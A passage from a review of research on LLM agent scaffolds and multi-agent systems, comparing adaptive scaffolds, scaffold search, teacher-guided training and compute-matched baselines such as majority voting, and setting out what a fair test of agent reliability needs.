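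On a smaller set of 50 tasks, the full LAGO system fixed 30. It fixed 26 without dividing tasks, 24 without the library, and 28 when the content of the reused agents was shuffled. The differences are small, but they suggest that the library may help partly by adding structure to the prompts, whatever the stored agents contain.

The quality of the meta-agent may matter more. On 100 web-research questions, LAGO raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 33% to 46%. When the smaller Qwen3-30B divided the questions and DeepSeek did the rest, accuracy was 32%.

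There is also little evidence that growing the library helped. In a separate run on the same 150 tasks, LAGO reused stored agents 276 times and created 51 new ones. But the library started with 123 agents from other tasks, shrank to about 80 after merging and ended at 86. Wu and colleagues didn't test a version that kept the starting library unchanged.

### Working in unfamiliar environments

Preparing a pool of agents is harder if the developer doesn't know what environment the system will work in. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the same prompts and tools in three settings: ARC-AGI-3 (visual puzzle games with unexplained rules), AGI Maze (labyrinths) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks).

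The two versions of the agent differed in one instruction. In the baseline version, the instruction was for Codex to continue until it had finished. In the "stop-and-report" version, it was to stop and report any problem or uncertainty. No human read the reports. A script replied only with a reminder of the goal, a suggestion to reread the description of the environment if necessary, and an instruction to continue.

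The table gives scores on ARC-AGI-3, which reward completing levels in few actions, followed by the number of weighted tokens used, in millions. The third version adds a script that restarts a level after a "game over", and the last is an agent designed for these games.

| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted restarts | Specialized agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6%, 9.4 | 34.9%, 14.2 | 45.9%, 42.2 | 53.2%, 64.1 |
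| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5%, 16.1 | 52.4%, 20.2 | 61.4%, 45.5 | 71.1%, 63.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8%, 16.3 | 77.3%, 16.6 | 84.6%, 18.4 | 92.2%, 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6%, 15.3 | 91.0%, 18.0 | 93.3%, 18.9 | 97.9%, 26.3 |

Stop-and-report is a very simple form of adaptation, since the agent's uncertainty triggers the reminder. Rodionov developed it on ARC-AGI-3, so the labyrinths are a better test of whether it works on other tasks. It scored higher on the labyrinths in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points.

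The restart script shows that a fixed rule can work better than leaving the choice to the model. Codex already had instructions to restart after a "game over" and to avoid other restarts. Moving that decision to a script closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap to the specialized agent. Higher scores came with higher costs in every row. The experiments don't separate the effect of better use of information from that of extra reasoning.

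More experience didn't always help either. GPT-5.5 did worse on the real labyrinth after working through seven practice ones, and this was true for both instructions and both levels of effort.

### Searching for a scaffold

A scaffold search makes most of its design choices before deployment. It generates a scaffold, runs it on development tasks, and changes it based on the results. It can change several parts together or return to an earlier design, unlike a method that only adds components one at a time.

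*HarnessFlow* (2026) used a tree search, which branches out from promising scaffold designs. On τ²-bench, changes that included reviewing actions and continuing to troubleshoot raised the validation score from 59.4% to 81.3%. The search used that same score to choose among designs, so the rise probably overstates the gain on new conversations. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), 23 rounds of search produced a scaffold that let a small model match a leading one on a budget-approval task at 8% of the cost.

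These savings apply to running the finished scaffold and don't include the resources used to search for it. *HarnessForge* (2026) counts trial runs in its search budget, but not calls to the model that designs the scaffolds.

*MLExpert* (2026) ran a fairer test by optimizing a scaffold for GPT-4.1-nano on the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, then freezing it and testing it on three other years. The scaffold was more accurate than fixed majority voting and used fewer model calls. This is good evidence that searching for a scaffold can help, but the search produced a single fixed scaffold, so the test doesn't show that changing the scaffold from task to task would help.

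Developers can also run several designs at once and drop the weak ones. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 search procedures on three mathematical problems with four models, using equal numbers of model calls for each problem and model. No procedure was reliably best. Stopping weak runs early and giving their calls to stronger ones beat both a randomly chosen procedure and running several without reallocating calls. This requires a trustworthy score partway through a run, which a customer service agent usually lacks.

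### AutoScaffold: help that disappears after training

A scaffold that suits a model today may not suit it after more training. *PATS* (2026) measured the benefit of a fixed library of written skills as a small model learned simulated household tasks. At the start, the library raised the success rate by 37.8% relative to having no help. After 40 training steps, the gain was 3.5%.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, therefore had a teacher model, GPT-5.5, keep revising the help while a smaller student model trained. The student attempts each task several times and learns from the difference between its successes and failures. If every attempt fails, it learns nothing from that task. With G attempts and a chance p of success on each, the probability of getting both successes and failures is

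1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

The chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is about 8% if each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, and 83% if each has a 20% chance. A hint that produces a few successes can make a hard task useful for training.

Every 10 training steps, the update works like this:

1. The teacher looks at success rates, reads some of the student's attempts and reviews its own earlier decisions.
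2. It diagnoses the failures in each type of task and writes, edits or removes a short strategy. For example, when the student kept placing only one of two objects, the teacher added advice on finding the second.
3. The student tries separate validation tasks with no help, with the current strategy and with the proposed one.
4. The teacher uses the results to choose a strategy and decides how often to show it, up to half the time.

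The student takes the final test without any of this help. On the household tasks, a student with 1.5 billion parameters reached 93.9%, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO, the same kind of training without a teacher. These averages weight the task types differently. When all six types are weighted equally, GiGPO scores 84.6% and the gap widens to 9.4 points. The gains were smaller on questions that required searching (4 points) and in mathematics (1.4 to 2 points).

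Removing parts of the method had large effects on the household tasks:

| Version | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Full AutoScaffold | 93.9% |
| Updates every 20 steps | 90.4% |
| Updates every 5 steps | 90.1% |
| GiGPO, with no teacher | 86.7% |
| Strategies always shown | 86.0% |
| Fixed sample of failures, no memory | 85.3% |
| No trial runs of new strategies | 79.8% |
| Fixed set of published skills | 78.6% |

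Badly chosen help was therefore worse than none. But the fixed skills are a weak comparison, because they weren't written for this student. A better test continued training the same partly trained student for 20 steps with the revised strategies, the previous ones or none. The revised strategies gave the highest success at every point tested. Both sets came from the same teacher, so this is fairly direct evidence that updating the strategies helped.

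The teacher's calls cost a few dollars per training run, and the trial runs add to that. After training, the student needs no auxiliary agents, so there is no added cost per task.

### Comparing with the best fixed scaffold

The next comparison concerns writing a new workflow for every question, an approach that *OOPMAS* (2026) takes by choosing the roles, tools and order of work afresh each time. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, compared another such method, ScoreFlow, with the best single workflow that AFlow found. Both answered unseen test questions:

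| Test | Best fixed workflow | New workflow per question |
|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH (competition math) | 82.9% | 84.4% |

The differences are small, although several of these tests leave little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues argue that repeating the fixed workflow provides most of the benefit. Five runs of that workflow produced at least one right answer for 83.4% of the MATH questions, slightly below ScoreFlow's 84.4%, but a user wouldn't know which of the five answers to trust. The two methods' search budgets weren't matched, and AFlow's search alone used about 1 million to 100 million tokens.

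*MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) compared a router that adapts to each task with one that uses a fixed route for each type of work, such as research or data analysis. The adaptive router's success rate was 2.7 points higher, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Its cost per successful task was almost the same, at 3.67 units compared with 3.63 for the fixed router.

Choosing a scaffold for each task gave a larger gain in Zhang and colleagues' Harness-S, where several language models vote on which scaffold to use. Before voting, the models see each scaffold's results on similar tasks and a description of when it helps. This raised average success by 4 to 9 points over one fixed scaffold, across three benchmarks and two model sizes. But the fixed scaffold came from a different search, so the gain may partly reflect a better pool of designs. Both methods made the same number of attempts, but that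 count excludes the model calls used for voting.

*Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (2026) comes closest to a fully controlled comparison. It gave adaptive methods, fixed teams and an AFlow-style search equal budgets that covered the search itself, then tested them under unfamiliar conditions. Its adaptive method did significantly better than the best alternative. However, the alternatives were the study's own reimplementations, so the original systems might have done better.

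The other studies have only part of this control. iCAT-agent's test of always exploring shows little benefit apart from cost, and AutoScaffold is compared with its previous strategies over only 20 training steps at a time. Dang and colleagues included a searched fixed workflow but didn't match the search effort. LAGO isn't compared with a frozen library, and Rodionov's study doesn't include a comparison with a searched scaffold. None of the comparisons with a searched fixed scaffold used customer service conversations.

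## Separating better design from more computation

Adding auxiliary agents to a base agent usually increases the number of model calls. If the combined system also solves more tasks, the reason could be its design or the extra computation. To tell which, researchers have to give the base agent the same amount of computation to use in a simpler way. It could generate more reasoning before each action, produce several answers and take a vote, or run on a larger model.

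Anthropic's 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which Claude Opus 4 directed several Claude Sonnet 4 agents. Anthropic reports that it outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test, and says such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. According to figures from the post quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many.

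The 80% is a correlation on one kind of task. More tokens on BrowseComp usually mean more pages searched, which would not help much with a task like exchanging an office chair. The figure also doesn't show that a single agent with the same number of tokens would have matched the team. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent*, upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 gave a larger improvement than doubling the token budget of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

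### What to hold equal

Auxiliary agents often reread the policy and conversation that the base agent has just read, so they add far more input tokens than output tokens. The result of a comparison can therefore depend on whether the researcher holds input or output tokens equal.

A hypothetical agent handles a request in 10 calls, each reading 10,000 tokens. A scaffold adds 10 auxiliary calls that read the same text. With the scaffold, the agent writes 4,000 tokens in total and solves 66% of tasks. Without it, the agent solves 64% with moderate reasoning (4,000 tokens written) and 70% with heavy reasoning (10,000). Reading costs $1 per million tokens and writing costs $5. Each call takes two seconds, plus one second for every 100 tokens written.

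The base agent may use either level of thinking, as long as it stays within what the scaffold used.

| Quantity held equal | Scaffold (66%) | Base agent, moderate thinking (64%) | Base agent, hard thinking (70%) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion tokens | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | Scaffold |
| Total tokens | 204,000 | 104,000 | 110,000 | Base agent |
| Model calls | 20 | 10 | 10 | Base agent |
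| Money | $0.22 | $0.12 | $0.15 | Base agent |
| Money, with reading at a tenth of the price | $0.04 | $0.03 | $0.06 | Scaffold |
| Time | 80 s | 60 s | 120 s | Scaffold |

The fifth row matters because many providers charge less for text they have recently processed. The right quantity to compare depends on the purpose. A company that pays per token cares about money, while a customer waiting for a reply cares about time. Yang and Shi's shared ledger held completion tokens equal, the choice that favors the scaffold in this example, but the team of agents still did worse.

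### Equal thinking budgets

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) limited only thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning before its final answer. They tested four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks that require combining several facts. The single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while each of five multi-agent designs had to divide the same budget among its agents.

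The table compares the single agent with two of the five multi-agent designs. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, workers solve them in order, and a final call combines the results. In the debate design, two agents answer and then criticize each other. The scores are averages over the four models and two benchmarks.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
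|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, no system had room for useful reasoning, so the teams' lead there is little evidence of better design. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, although debate almost caught up at the larger budgets. Some models were exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, for example, debate beat the standard single agent by 3 to 5 points at every budget from 500 tokens up.

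The systems didn't have to use their full token budget. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as many thinking tokens in the sequential design as it did alone, but it was less accurate. Tran and Kiela caution that their count of Gemini's thinking tokens is approximate.

They explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If agents write their messages using only the context C, the messages M can't contain more information about the correct answer Y than C does:

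information about Y in M ≤ information about Y in C

An ideal reader of the full context would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages, but real models can do worse with the full context. In Lodha and colleagues' experiment with hotel receipts, GPT-5 did better after a program removed most of the history. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context given to Qwen3-30B. The sequential design overtook the single agent when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, but not when they added irrelevant sentences.

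None of these tests involved tools, which can bring in new information. A verifier that looks up a booking date may learn something that isn't in the agent's context, and in that case the inequality no longer favors the single agent.

### Five answers and a vote

A model can also use extra computation to answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared a vote over five answers with six methods that design multi-agent systems automatically, including AFlow. The table gives the results for GPT-5 and the total cost of each test. The last column shows whichever of the six methods scored highest, which favors the automatic designs because a developer would not know the best one in advance.

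| Benchmark | One answer | Five answers with a vote | Best automatic design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.1%, $7 | 87.4%, $46 | 87.0%, $39 |
| HLE-Maths (advanced mathematics) | 29.9%, $34 | 33.9%, $116 | 38.2%, $1,288 |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software repairs) | 43.9%, $15 | 57.1%, $286 | 56.0%, $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 83.3%, $13 | 83.9%, $67 | 81.6%, $126 |

The vote won everywhere except on HLE-Maths, where a second automatic design scored 37.6% for $147, so that gain didn't require a huge budget. Jwalapuram and colleagues describe the automatic systems as up to ten times as expensive as the vote, but in their results some cost less than the vote and one cost 31 times as much. The comparison favors the vote, because the published baseline scores are the best observed across several sets of runs.

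Many of the automatic systems amounted to taking a vote among several answers. In one system, the GPT-5 agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. Seven of the 14 final workflows that AFlow produced just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers.

Paying for a stronger model was often a much better use of money. On GPQA Diamond, one automatic design with GPT-4o scored 53.0% for $7.90, while GPT-5 scored 87.1% for $7.24 with a single answer per question.

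Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a test that should suit a team of agents. Given long tables of share prices, the system must work out which of several investors could have reached a profit target first. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with a vote over five answers, which cost $478, and 63.0% with the best automatic design, which cost almost twice as much. A system the researchers designed by hand scored 96.5% for $555. In that system, one agent extracted the relevant prices for each investor, another did the calculations, and ordinary code directed them and compared the results.

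More computation can't explain a gain of almost 40 points at nearly the same cost. But the design included a program that the baseline lacked, which may have contributed as much to the gain as the separate agents did. The gain also depended on the model. With GPT-4o, the design scored 22.6% and the vote scored 22.1%.

### PACE: samples, thinking and communication

*PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation), a method published in November 2026, sorts systems by what each model call can read:

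- **More samples:** independent calls answer the question, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines them.
- **More thinking:** one chain of calls continues, each reading only the chain's own earlier output.
- **More agents:** at least one call reads the output of another chain.

A separate verifier belongs in the last group because it reads what the base agent proposes. The method tracks six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to tools or outside checkers. A gain can be credited to communication only if the system beats a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource. A baseline that does equally well with no more of that resource is enough to rule out such a gain.

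For a debate, the number of samples that would use the same number of tokens is

samples = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

where K is the number of agents, T the number of rounds, and r the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. With three agents, two rounds, a prompt of 400 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, r is 0.2 and the result is 7.2. A debate among three agents should therefore face a vote over eight samples. A vote over three, one for each agent, would use less than half as many tokens.

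*PACE* applies this to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. In 318 cases, a study reported both a single answer and a vote. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 of these cases, but in 53 of the 123 it did not beat the vote. Most of those 53 leads over the single answer were small enough to be due to chance. Across all comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average.

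This audit includes the two previous studies among its nine, so it is not independent of them. Six of the nine are skeptical audits, and one study supplies more than a third of the configurations, so the average is not a reliable estimate of how often teams help in general.

The paper's own experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds, starting from the first five answers in the voting pool, so debate and voting differed only in the messages that followed. Debate scored 56.7% with about 19,600 tokens per question, and a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with about 14,000. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so debate might be slightly better or somewhat worse. A design that used a second layer of calls to combine the first answers did clearly worse than voting,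 by 7 points.

Debate also made the agents agree unanimously on a wrong answer more often, on 16.4% of the questions compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Replacing each message with one about a different question lowered accuracy only from 56.7% to 55.0%, which suggests that the content of the messages contributed little.

The second task was meant to give communication a fair chance. Five agents chose among four candidates. All of them saw the criteria that favored a wrong candidate, but each saw only two of the six that favored the right one. Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote using about the same number of tokens scored 1.0%. This gain meets the rule for crediting gains, but an equal-budget comparison isn't informative when the baseline can't do the task. Random guessing would score 25%, debate with irrelevant messages scored 24.8%, and one call that saw all the evidence scored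 92.5%.

The experiment can't test the effect of longer thinking, because this model has no thinking mode. The model is also small, and stronger ones may make better use of messages.

### Doubts about capability thresholds

*PACE* also questions the 45% rule. Success rates in the nine studies varied with the benchmark and the model, and either could be the real reason a team helps. A regression on the studies' results showed no break at any threshold. Tran and Kiela's data also contain a counterexample. With 500 thinking tokens, Qwen3-30B alone answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly, yet it did slightly better than the sequential and debate teams on both benchmarks.

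The paper does describe one way a threshold could arise. Suppose that in each round of discussion, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents are right beforehand, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × a − p × b

which is zero at p = a / (a + b). If a is 0.82 times b, the threshold is 45%. The value 0.82 was chosen to match the published rule, so it is not evidence for it. The model does suggest that any threshold would move with the design. A reliable verifier that blocked most changes from right to wrong would reduce b and raise the threshold.

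### Why voting is harder when actions change records

Voting suits questions with short answers, because the samples can be compared and discarding the rejected ones does no harm. In customer service, five complete attempts would need five conversations with the same person and could change the database five times. A benchmark can run each attempt on its own copy of the database with its own simulated customer, but a company can't do this with a real customer.

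An agent could instead sample several candidates for its next action and take a vote before carrying one out. Five samples might all contain a call to exchange an item, and a program could check whether the function and arguments match. Replies to the customer are harder to compare because two equally good replies rarely have the same wording. A model would have to choose among them, and under *PACE*'s definitions that already counts as communication.

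Voting also fails when the samples share a mistake. If K answers have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth only

K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. Five answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. An agent that misreads the exchange policy will probably misread it in most of its samples.

Voting can raise pass^k without auxiliary agents, so it matters when judging whether a scaffold improves reliability. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of making the one decision that settles a task, and its samples are independent. A majority vote over five samples raises that chance to 68% and pass^5 from 8% to 15%. A scaffold that produces a similar rise may be no better than repeated sampling with a vote.

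A fair baseline for a tool-using agent therefore needs extra computation in another form, such as a higher thinking level, a larger model at the same price, or sampling each proposed change several times and acting only if most samples agree. Thinking can be a strong competitor to a scaffold, as it was to FAMA on the airline tasks. For verifiers, Kang and colleagues' comparison with self-review came close to a fair test, but it didn't match computation, as Yang and Shi note.

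If the scaffold includes an outside checker, such as a program that tests each call against the records, the baseline should have it too. Otherwise the comparison measures the value of the checker rather than the agents around it.

### What a convincing test of reliability needs

The main measure should be pass^k, over enough tasks to detect a realistic gain. If a scaffold made 10% of tasks consistently solvable and another 4% inconsistent, the net gain would be 6 points. By a standard calculation for paired results, an 80% chance of detecting that gain requires about 300 tasks, far more than either τ-bench domain contains. Running the same tasks more often improves the estimate for each one, but it can't show how the scaffold would do on other tasks.

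Chance can produce large score differences between systems that should perform alike. *PACE* cites an experiment by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy in which two equivalent configurations of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by 10 points on τ²-bench retail tasks with one random seed and scored the same with another.

The two systems being compared should have the same budget, fixed before anyone sees the results. No single quantity measures all the resources a system uses, so researchers should also report tokens read and written, calls, money and time. They should include the resources used to find the scaffold.

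The test tasks must be new to the person or program that chose the auxiliary agents. *PACE* simulated a choice among 20 designs, none of which had a real advantage. Picking the best-scoring one without accounting for the search falsely showed an improvement 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a procedure that kept choosing and testing separate.

The same model, with the same settings, should simulate the customer for both systems. This keeps the comparison fair but doesn't make the customer realistic. Yang and Shi cite work by Zhou and colleagues showing that many simulated customers are too cooperative and that agents succeed more often with them than with real people. Repeating the test with a second simulated customer would show whether the result depends on the first.

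Finally, researchers should report which failures changed. For a verifier, they should list the tasks it fixed and the tasks it broke. They should also count wrongful changes, missing changes and exhausted budgets separately, because a company may accept some missed exchanges to prevent wrongful refunds.

A control like the irrelevant messages in the debate experiment would help explain any gain. For a constraint extractor, the researchers could give the base agent a checklist written for another customer's request. If the wrong checklist raised pass^k as much as the correct one did, the rules on the correct checklist could not be the reason for the gain.
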